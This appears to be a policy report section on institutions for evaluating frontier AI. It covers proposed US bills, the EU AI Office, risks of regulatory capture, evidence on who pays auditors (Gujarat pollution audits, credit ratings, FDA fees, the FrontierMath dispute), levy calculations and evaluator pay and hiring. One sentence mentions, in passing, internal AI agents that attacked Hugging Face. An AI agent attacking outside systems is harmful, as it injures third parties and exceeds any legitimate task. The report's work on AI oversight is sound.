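Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.

The two bills differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, the product would stay off the market until the regulator approved it, as under the drug law after 1962. Under the SAFE draft, a developer that met the standards could go ahead unless the Secretary intervened, which is closer to the drug law of 1938. Requiring approval protects the public better if the regulator is short of staff, because a dangerous model cannot reach the market simply because the regulator ran out of time. But the shortage would also delay safe models, and developers would press the regulator to approve them quickly.

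The MONITOR Act would give its regulator a stronger veto than the SAFE draft would, but fewer evaluators of its own, because IVOs would do the testing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and for a law requiring every company to accept them. If those monitors were private verifiers, the regulator would still need enough experts to tell when a verifier was wrong.

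### Europe's AI Office

The EU AI Office is the closest working example of a regulator with both legal powers and its own evaluators. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough to establish whether the developer has complied, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It can also ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

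A developer must notify the Commission when a model reaches the legal threshold for "systemic risk", which the law presumes happens at 10²⁵ computing operations. It does not need to wait for a reply or get the office's approval before releasing the model.

In 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but only a minority could test a frontier model. The others included lawyers, economists, policy officials and people who promote European AI. The office has hired many of its technology specialists as contract or temporary staff, whose jobs at the Commission usually last no more than six years. This makes it easier to bring in people with recent experience, but they will have to leave just as they become experienced regulators.

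The office fills part of this gap with outside experts. In 2025 the Commission offered about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, divided into contracts on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. METR's advisory contract covers loss of control. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can also help with evaluations and send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which may lead the Commission to investigate.

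This arrangement fits Stein and colleagues' advice reasonably well, because they accept outside experts for the most critical tests if a public body appoints them. The office's permanent experts still have to write good contracts and judge the results. If the office has too few permanent experts, contractors may end up deciding what to test as well as how to test it.

The table compares these arrangements.

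| Regulator or proposal | Who does the testing? | Does a product need approval first? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, for new drugs | Companies, with FDA staff reviewing the data | Yes | FDA |
| NRC, for nuclear plants | Owners, with NRC inspectors on site | Yes, to operate | NRC |
| EU AI Office | Developers, with checks by the office or experts it appoints | No | European Commission |
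| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | No, but it must meet federal standards | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Yes | New regulator in the Commerce Department |

The EU's powers are too recent for anyone to know how a developer would respond to a serious confrontation. The Commission has said it will concentrate on whether companies that signed its code of practice are following it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Those companies write their own safety frameworks under the code, so the office will spend much of its early effort checking whether they have followed their own plans.

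### Delay and cost

Critics of approval usually object that it delays useful products. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year. Other researchers replied that the decline had begun before the law and that other countries had seen one too. But regulators do have a reason to be slow, because the public will blame them for approving a dangerous product and few people will notice a cure that arrives late.

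The FDA aims to complete a standard review of a new drug about ten months after accepting the application. A leading AI developer would probably replace its model several times in that period.

Tests can be much faster if evaluators have built them beforehand, as AISI had for its four-day cyber test of GPT-6.2 Astra. Evaluators inside a company could also start testing during training. Since 2023, China has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, and its developers still release models rapidly. But that system mainly covers political and other forbidden content, so it is weak evidence of how long a good test for dangerous abilities would take.

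Writing the rules is slower. If Congress passed the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. AI Central reports that European negotiators postponed rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, because the technical standards were not ready. Similarly, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that the most important requirements in a proposed American framework depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. Giving a regulator access to models before the standards are final would help it write them, but passing a law sooner would not solve the problem.

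Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can build enough expertise or adapt quickly enough to do most frontier audits. They would leave much of that work to private auditors and have public authorities set and enforce the rules. CAISI's record justifies this doubt more than AISI's does, and the difference between the two suggests that a government's ability to do these audits depends a lot on funding.

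The sums are modest for a national regulator. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per employee, a staff of 300 would cost $105 million a year, about a quarter of what America's audit regulator spends. Just placing six government evaluators at each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would cost $12.6 million a year, though even that exceeds CAISI's appropriation for fiscal 2026. Fees from developers could cover the cost, as they do for much of the FDA's drug review, but they would tie the regulator financially to the companies.

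### One regulator to capture

Concentrating power in one agency also makes that agency worth capturing. A developer that wanted weaker evaluations, or a president who wanted to help a favoured company or punish a critic, would need to influence only that agency rather than every evaluator in a system of several.

*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the July version of the Act would have let the Commerce Secretary choose the head of the new regulator without Senate confirmation, although that person would have been among the most important AI regulators in the world. The White House has already removed one head of CAISI after four days.

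A commission with several members and fixed terms would be harder, though not impossible, to take over. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five commissioners, and in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, before his term ended.

Another answer is to divide the decisions among officials, private verifiers and the courts. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends the June draft of the Great American AI Act partly on these grounds. Dividing the decisions would protect companies from an official with a grudge, but it would also give a reckless developer more chances to delay, and the model might already be in use by the time a judge ruled.

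A regulator could keep the power to act quickly and still face outside checks. Congress could let developers appeal after an emergency order, and give METR or another body access to the same models so that people outside the regulator also knew what the tests had found. Congress could also protect the regulator's evaluators from their own bosses. FDA leaders have sometimes overruled the scientists who reviewed a drug, and an AI regulator's leaders would face at least as much pressure to do so. The law could require these leaders to publish their evaluators' advice with each decision, leaving out only what would help an attacker. They could still reject the advice, but they would have to explain why.

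## Whether the source of money changes the findings

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 a court there ordered factories that could cause heavy pollution to have a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's air emissions and waste water, and reported to the factory and to the state's pollution control board.

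The rules included some sensible safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate from the board, which could withdraw it if they filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of them.

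### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Of the 473 plants that needed this kind of audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, they randomly assigned about half to follow new rules for two years. The rest kept the old rules. Because the assignment was random, any large difference that later appeared between the groups was probably due to the rules.

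The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

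Near the end, the researchers also sent the colleges to some plants that were still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had also reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Honest mistakes would not cluster just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

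The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false readings remained, since auditors under the new rules still put 39% of plants just below the particle limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

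Plants under the new rules also polluted 28% less, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' research network. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Honest audits changed what a plant did mainly when the board was likely to punish it severely. The board usually cut off a plant's electricity or threatened to close it only for very large violations, so plants slightly over the limit had less reason to clean up.

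### Four changes at once

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors out of a central fund, because there were too few plants to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. If a fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, the plants would choose lenient ones. Auditors assigned by the board could still take bribes or invent readings if nobody checked their work.

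The evidence about two parts of the new rules is weaker. Pay for accuracy began in the second year, and the pollution that auditors reported jumped at the same time under the new rules but not under the old ones. Something else could have changed then, but the simplest explanation is that the bonus made auditors more honest. The repeat checks may also have had their own effect. When the colleges checked one of an auditor's clients late in the experiment, that auditor became more accurate at plants under the old rules, even though those plants still chose and paid for their audits.

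In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state. Software now matches auditors to plants, so neither auditors nor officials can choose the match. The polluters still pay for the audits, but the fee is fixed, and they cannot choose their auditor or dismiss one who reports bad news. The experiment did not test this arrangement, because the researchers had raised the money for the central fund themselves. But most of the reasons Duflo and colleagues give for the old system's failure concern the plant's control over the auditor, and the 2015 rules remove much of that control.

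The Gujarat rules would be harder to use for AI evaluation than for pollution auditing. The researchers in Gujarat could draw on more than 20 auditing firms each year, but a fund that needed someone to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons might find only two or three qualified organisations. A developer could then guess which one it would get.

Repeat checks would also be less conclusive for AI evaluations. Two laboratories that test the same waste water should get nearly the same answer, but METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended heavily on the method, so a second evaluator could honestly have reached a very different figure. If METR's pay had depended on matching that figure, METR would have had a reason to guess what the other evaluator would do. Repeat checks would work better for simpler claims, such as whether an evaluator ran the tests it listed and counted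 the failures correctly.

### When the borrower pays for the rating

Credit ratings provide a longer record of what happens when companies pay the people who judge them. American rating agencies used to sell their bond ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

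Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, and the gap disappeared. That rise saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. The increase appeared only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

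Higher ratings can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same switch and reports that the agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults, and predicted them sooner. They also tended to give their more optimistic ratings to companies that later made higher profits. One explanation is that a company tells a rating agency more when the two have a contract. Payment could have given the agencies better information and also made them more generous, so both studies could be right.

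This defence of issuer payment is weaker for AI evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture but not METR, yet promises both access comparable to an employee's, so a developer can evidently share confidential information with an evaluator it doesn't pay.

More recent research suggests that the size of the client matters. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared a rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. An evaluator with 20 clients could therefore risk annoying one of them more easily than an evaluator with two. Few evaluators could find 20 frontier developers to work for, though they could take other kinds of clients.

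Charging the users of a rating creates a different bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) presents preliminary evidence that raters favour the investors who pay them. An investor who already owns a bond, for example, may not want its rating to fall. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot an inaccurate rating.

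Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention as possible funders, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. That is a good reason to trust insurer-funded evaluations of the ordinary accidents a policy covers. But because a policy has a maximum payout, an insurer would lose no more from an AI disaster far above that limit than from an accident that just reached it. It therefore has little financial reason to pay for research into the worst disasters.

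### Drug companies' fees and the FDA's deadlines

The FDA is the best-known example of a regulator that charges the companies it judges. In 1992 Congress allowed it to collect fees from drug companies, and in return the FDA agreed to review their applications faster. That agreement led to its ten-month target for standard reviews, which it aims to meet for 90% of applications.

KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that industry fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA expected to spend on new drug reviews in 2008. The share has since risen, with fees covering roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs in recent years. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit one application with clinical data.

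These fees give companies much less control than Gujarat's plants had over their auditors. A drug company cannot choose its reviewer, and it gets no refund if the FDA rejects the drug on the evidence. But the law authorising the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry, including how long it has to review a drug.

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined whether the FDA's review deadlines made drugs less safe. At first, the researchers found that 14% of drugs approved close to a deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons or required to carry the FDA's most serious warning, compared with 3% of other drugs.

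The FDA objected within a day. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency could not reproduce the numbers, and Douglas Throckmorton, one of its deputy directors, said it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter conceded that the study had missed four or five warnings, but said the FDA had missed some too. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few drugs could change the result a lot.

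Carpenter and three other colleagues published a follow-up in 2012 that again linked tight deadlines to safety problems. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that this study also contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the data and allowing for those explanations, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had some interest in defending the agency, but Carpenter also had an interest in defending his earlier work.

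The deadline studies are weak evidence that hurried reviews harmed patients, because a drug with worrying data may both take longer to review and turn out to be more dangerous, whether or not there is a deadline. They are even weaker evidence against fees, because Congress could also impose deadlines on an agency funded entirely by taxpayers. The fees also had the clear benefit of letting the FDA hire many more reviewers.

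Developers might agree to pay a fee to an AI regulator only if the regulator had to meet a deadline, and they would probably ask for decisions within weeks. Congress could avoid this bargain by setting the fee in one law and letting the regulator decide how long each evaluation needs.

### FrontierMath and the late disclosure

One of the best-known funding disputes in AI evaluation concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Leading models could solve fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%, and around the same time Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the test.

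Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said its contract had stopped it from disclosing this until around the launch of o3, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them, and that it was preparing a separate set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not have.

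The public version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had announced a higher score, but for an earlier version of the model, probably with more computing power per problem, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers or that Epoch wrote questions to suit its funder.

FrontierMath is an example of a company paying for a test and getting secrecy and an early look at the answers as part of the deal, not of a company buying a good score. Either the secrecy or the early look can make an honest result hard to believe. Epoch could have avoided most of the trouble at little expense by naming its funder from the start and keeping more of the solutions to itself. An evaluator funded by a government or a charity should also keep its answers from developers, since a developer that has seen them can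 train on them.

### Who can cut the money

Evaluation bodies can get money from user fees, levies and pooled funds. A user fee here means a charge set by law that a regulated company pays towards the cost of its regulator's work. A levy is a compulsory charge on a whole industry, including companies that no one evaluated that year. In a pooled fund, a third party collects money from many companies, chooses the evaluators and pays them.

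| Funding model | Who can cut the money? | Who chooses the evaluator? | How steady is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation, as for CAISI | Legislators | The government | Can change every year |
| User fee, as for FDA drug reviews | Legislators | The regulator, which uses its own staff | Fairly steady until the law comes up for renewal |
| Levy, as for America's audit regulator | Legislators, or officials who approve the budget | The body that receives the levy | Steady if the industry has many payers |
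| Pooled fund | Contributors if it is voluntary, legislators if it is compulsory | The fund's administrator | Depends mostly on whether companies must pay |
| Philanthropy, as for METR | Donors | The evaluator picks its work, but needs the developer's consent for private access | Lasts as long as the grants |
| Developer-pays, as for Accenture at Anthropic | The developer | The developer | Lasts as long as the contract |

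A company's money is least likely to influence an evaluator's findings when the company cannot stop paying. America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, recovers nearly all of its budget from the industry. It charges an annual fee of roughly $5 million for each operating reactor, and bills companies about $300 for each hour its staff spend on their applications and inspections. The fees reimburse the Treasury, but Congress decides how much the NRC may spend, and owners must pay even if they dislike an inspector's report.

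The industry's wishes can still influence the NRC. Officials allowed the delay at Davis-Besse although the plant's owner had no power over their budget. Protecting an evaluator's income removes one reason to be lenient, but officials may still sympathise with a company or worry about the cost of closing it.

Hourly charges give companies a reason to complain whenever an inspector asks another question, and may discourage small companies from asking the regulator for advice. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reduce its hourly rate for companies developing advanced reactors. If an AI regulator charged by the hour, a thorough investigation would cost a developer more than a careless one, a problem that a flat annual charge would avoid.

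America's audit regulator, the PCAOB, gets most of its money from "accounting support fees", which listed companies and firms that trade securities pay according to their size. Kalkar and colleagues note that companies can face legal action if they don't pay. The large accounting firms that the PCAOB inspects most closely do not provide most of its income, so it can criticise them without upsetting its main funders. A similar body for AI could charge large businesses that buy AI services, since they would benefit from knowing which models were safe. Brundage and colleagues list such customers among those who could pay for audits.

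A levy makes a body less dependent on the yearly competition for public money, but the government can still limit its budget or close it. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve the PCAOB's budget each year. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, though that part of the bill failed in the Senate.

Philanthropic funding avoids dependence on politicians and developers, but donors have their own interests. A charity worried about human extinction might pay to test whether a model can help make biological weapons, and show little interest in whether it gives bad medical advice. Donors who follow one another's judgement can also all stop funding at the same time. METR and the auditing institute AVERI publish rules about whose money they accept, which lets outsiders look for funders' influence.

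### Pooled funds

Businesses have shared the cost of safety inspections before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection organisations. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses this example to propose an AI Assessment Fund.

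Under their plan, leading AI companies would each contribute a share of what they invest in general-purpose AI. The suggested rate is 0.05% of capital expenditure, the money spent on lasting assets such as data centres. That would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025, based on investments of $19 billion to $100 billion each. An independent non-profit would run the fund and choose and pay the evaluators, who would have to move on to evaluating a different company after a set period.

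The plan has two weaknesses. Contributions would be voluntary, so a company could leave after a damaging report. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, to provide the initial funding and bring the founding members together. That might get the fund started quickly, but the companies would have a lot of influence over its original rules.

Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory fund. Under it, a company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary qualification, but could not pick the replacement. Evaluators would bid for work by submitting a plan, and the fund would compare prices only among evaluators with adequate methods, staff and security. It would pay the chosen evaluator for completing agreed stages, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

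Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, testing corrected systems and investigating incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block this spending. A fund that only assigned and paid evaluators would have no equivalent of the Gujarat repeat checks, and the reserve would partly fill that gap. Other money would help new evaluators enter the field and pay for developing methods that everyone could use.

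A few existing institutions show how parts of such a fund might work. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by an outside expert, known as a "skilled person". The firm always pays, but the regulator can appoint the expert itself. An AI regulator could use the same power after an accident to order an investigation that no one had budgeted for.

Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on the company's platforms, has a trust that initially received $130 million from Meta. The company cannot take the money back, and it needs the trustees' consent to end a board member's contract. But the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. A developer could protect an evaluator in the same way for a few years, though the evaluator would become more vulnerable as the money ran out.

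The Health Effects Institute, an American body that studies air pollution, is a more encouraging example. The Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it, but separate committees choose and review its research without the funders' involvement. In the late 1990s, after industry groups had attacked studies linking fine particles to early deaths, the institute arranged a new analysis of those studies. The analysis, published in 2000, largely confirmed the link, even though car companies were helping to fund the institute and the conclusion was likely to cost them money. This is only one case, however, and the agency, the institute's other main funder, wanted to regulate particles.

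### A levy that raises $100 million

A levy of $100 million a year would raise more than the $84 million that the Institute for Progress recommends for a well-equipped CAISI. The necessary rate is $100 million divided by the total revenue of the companies that pay. The rate would be 0.2% if their revenue were $50 billion, 0.1% if it were $100 billion, and 0.05% if it were $200 billion.

In the middle case, one company earns $50 billion and the others earn $50 billion between them. At 0.1%, the largest company would pay $50 million, half the total. If each employee cost $350,000 a year, the full levy would support about 286 people. If the largest company stopped paying, perhaps because it had gone bankrupt or won a court case against the levy, the body could afford only about 143.

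The table shows how this changes with the largest company's share. In each row, all the companies together earn $100 billion at the start.

| Largest company's share of the levy | Income left if it stops paying | Employees the rest could support | Rate the others would need to pay to restore $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $80 million | 229 | 0.125% |
| 50% | $50 million | 143 | 0.2% |
| 80% | $20 million | 57 | 0.5% |

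If the fund were voluntary, a company that paid half of it could threaten to leave whenever it disliked a report, and evaluators would know that 143 jobs depended on its staying. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but the company would still have the most to gain from lobbying for a lower rate. Cutting the rate from 0.1% to 0.09% would save it $5 million a year.

A reserve would give legislators time to respond if a large payer disappeared. An extra charge of 0.02% of revenue for five years would raise $100 million, enough to replace the largest company's contribution for two years. The body could also cap each company's contribution at a quarter of the total, but smaller competitors would then pay 0.15% of their revenue, three times the largest company's rate of 0.05%. A reserve seems fairer, and an extra 0.02% is unlikely to change any developer's plans.

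Deciding which revenue to count would be harder than calculating the rate. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so a levy on all revenue would charge them far more than a developer that sold only AI. A levy on AI revenue alone would encourage companies to record their AI sales as something else. It would also miss a developer that built a powerful model and used it only internally, as OpenAI was doing with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

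Koivula and Tlaie's charge on capital expenditure would apply to investment in models before they earned any money. However, some developers rent much of their computing power, so the data centres appear in another company's accounts. A levy on the computing power, whether owned or rented, that each developer uses to train and run its models would cover both cases. Developers would have to report how much they used to whoever collected the levy, and evaluators could check the figure while on the premises.

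## Whether evaluation bodies can hire and keep experts

A levy of $100 million a year would support 286 people only if qualified evaluators accepted roughly the $195,200 salary that the Institute for Progress (IFP) assumed. Frontier developers offer far more, as do some of the non-profits that evaluate them. Governments find it hardest to compete because pay scales and recruitment rules limit what they can offer and how quickly.

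### What evaluators earn

The US government pays most of its professional staff on a common scale, the General Schedule. Pay on this scale is capped at $197,200 in 2026, which is also the rate for some senior officials in OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026). In the NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), which covers the nuclear regulator's staff around Dallas, the top three steps of the highest grade all pay $197,200. Staff who reach the first of these steps get no rise for reaching the next two.

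CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has its own performance-based pay system, but its advertised pay stops at the same figure. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) offered $121,785 to $197,200 to evaluate American and foreign models. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of federal pay higher, at around $250,000, but that is roughly what a cabinet secretary earns.

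The pay gap between government and industry starts at entry level. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent* compares an entry-level federal salary of $55,000 with $145,000 for a similar AI job at a mid-tier technology company.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) offers its technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its August 2026 advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. This consists of an ordinary civil service salary plus a "technical allowance". At the highest level, the salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. AISI also pays 28.97% of the basic salary into a pension, or about £21,600 a year at that level.

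METR pays much more. It offers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, and will consider going well above that for exceptional researchers. It offers $328,000 to $579,000 for a *Platform Engineer, Application Security*, up from the $240,558 to $318,138 it offered for a *Senior Software Engineer* in early 2025. The jobs are different, so the increase may partly reflect scarcer skills.

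METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. If that is right, most of the remaining pay gap comes from shares, which a non-profit cannot offer. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. A few very senior people probably raise that average, so it is a poor guide to what a safety researcher would turn down by joining AISI.

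### The price of doubling or tripling pay

Suppose AISI has 100 technical staff who earn £105,000 on average, the middle of its range. Their pay comes to £10.5 million a year, about 16% of the institute's £66 million budget. In the table, the cost of any increase includes employer's National Insurance, a payroll tax of 15%. Suppose also that AISI would raise only the allowance, not the basic salary, so pension contributions would not change.

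| Average pay | Total pay for 100 people | Extra cost, with payroll tax | Extra cost as a share of £66 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| £105,000 | £10.5 million | none | none |
| £210,000 | £21 million | £12.1 million | 18% |
| £315,000 | £31.5 million | £24.2 million | 37% |

At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, doubling average pay would bring it to about $273,000, near the bottom of METR's range for researchers. Tripling it would bring it to about $410,000, near the top. If the extra money the British government promised AISI before the October Budget came to £40 million a year, it would cover even the larger rise.

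Matching developers' shares would cost far more than AISI's whole budget. At $1.5 million per person, shares for 100 people would come to $150 million a year, or about £115 million. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that the US government could not afford to keep hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries. That is true if competing means matching developers' full pay, including shares, but much less clear if it means matching METR, which has attracted good people without shares.

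AISI's main obstacle is probably political, because an average salary of £210,000 would exceed the Prime Minister's salary of about £170,000 and attract press attention. CAISI's problem is more basic, since its budget is too small. Its $10 million appropriation would support fewer than 30 people at IFP's estimated cost of $350,000 each.

Some officials worry that high pay would attract people who care less about public service. In the best test of this, the economists Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi advertised the same Mexican government jobs at different wages in randomly chosen places. They reported in 2013 that the higher wage attracted applicants who were more able and no less committed to public service. The jobs paid a few hundred dollars a month, so the result may not apply to machine learning researchers, but it doesn't support keeping salaries low to attract committed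 staff.

### How AISI gets round the usual competition

British law normally requires the civil service to fill jobs through fair and open competition, which can take months. The people AISI wanted to hire expected to start about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 AISI raised the problem with the Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment and can allow exceptions.

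Departments usually have to ask the Commission before making each senior appointment by exception. For AISI, the Commission tried out "class approvals", which allowed a limited number of hires for certain kinds of job before the candidates had been identified. AISI had to interview candidates on their technical skills and behaviour, and report regularly on whom it had hired. After AISI met these conditions, the Commission raised the limit, and it has since offered similar approvals to other organisations.

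The Civil Service Commission also publishes the names of the most senior people hired this way, so that outsiders can check for favouritism. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointments notified between April and October 2025. They include a head of alignment, a chief information security officer and several engineers, and all were for 24 months.

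The AI Security Institute (AISI) still screens candidates thoroughly. According to its *Careers* page, technical applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and then have two to four interviews. The Commission gives no average hiring time, but a week would be very quick for this process.

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and will sponsor their visas, though other staff must meet the civil service's stricter nationality rules. Security vetting limits this freedom. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* makes the job conditional on a clearance that normally requires five years' residence in Britain. The careers page gives two years as the usual minimum for that clearance, and the highest level requires ten. A researcher arriving from California could therefore join AISI but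 might not be able to do its most sensitive work.

CAISI can also skip part of the normal hiring process. NIST has "direct-hire authority" for occupations in which it has a severe shortage of candidates, so it does not have to rank applicants or give preference to military veterans. But NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page restricts employment to US citizens, which excludes many of the people who work at American developers. (The page uses CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

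NIST also warns applicants that they may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the government certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". Someone with a secure job at a developer might reasonably hesitate to apply.

None of CAISI's six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026, and AISI's careers page has also listed no technical vacancies. Either institute may still lack experts it needs, because an agency advertises only the jobs it can pay for.

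Another part of NIST shows how much the budget matters. The CHIPS Office, which subsidised American semiconductor factories, could spend 2% of its $39 billion programme, or $780 million, on staff, contracts and other running costs. The Roosevelt Institute's *Staff Up Quickly and Competently* calls this budget the office's most significant advantage. It also recommends that agencies put a senior official from outside the personnel department in charge of clearing hiring delays.

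### What other regulators gained from higher pay

In 1989, after hundreds of savings banks had failed, Congress let the federal banking regulators set their own salaries and told them to keep their pay comparable. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, stayed on the ordinary government pay scale. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that more than 1,000 people, about a third of the SEC's staff, had left between 1998 and 2000. In 2000 the SEC's lawyers, accountants and examiners were leaving at more than twice the rate of people in similar government jobs.

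Congress let the SEC raise salaries in 2002, and departures fell sharply. The higher pay probably helped, but the stock market had also crashed, so Wall Street had fewer jobs for the SEC's lawyers. The Enron and WorldCom scandals had also made the agency's work more prominent.

The SEC still struggled to fill the hundreds of new posts that Congress funded after those scandals. The normal hiring process was so slow that Congress passed another law in 2003 to let the agency recruit accountants, economists and examiners directly. An AI evaluation body would probably need both higher pay and faster hiring, since a generous salary does little good if candidates accept another offer before the government can make one.

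Keeping more staff did not guarantee that the SEC had the right skills. It received detailed warnings about the financier Bernard Madoff, but his fraud continued until he confessed in December 2008. The agency's inspector general found that it had sent inexperienced staff to examine his business. A pay reform for AI evaluators could fail in the same way if it retained lawyers and administrators but left nobody who could interpret an AI agent's transcripts.

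A 2016 law let the FDA appoint scientists and other specialists without the usual competitive hiring process and pay them up to the President's salary of $400,000. FDA managers told the GAO that this had helped them recruit and keep people. But in a 2022 review, the GAO found that the FDA had no agency-wide plan for its medical product workforce, which made it harder to know where the new power would be most useful.

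People also leave for reasons other than pay. The GAO reported in 2024 that the vacancy rate among the FDA's drug inspectors had risen from 9% in November 2021 to 16% in June 2024. Inspectors complained of frequent foreign travel and heavy workloads as well as their salaries.

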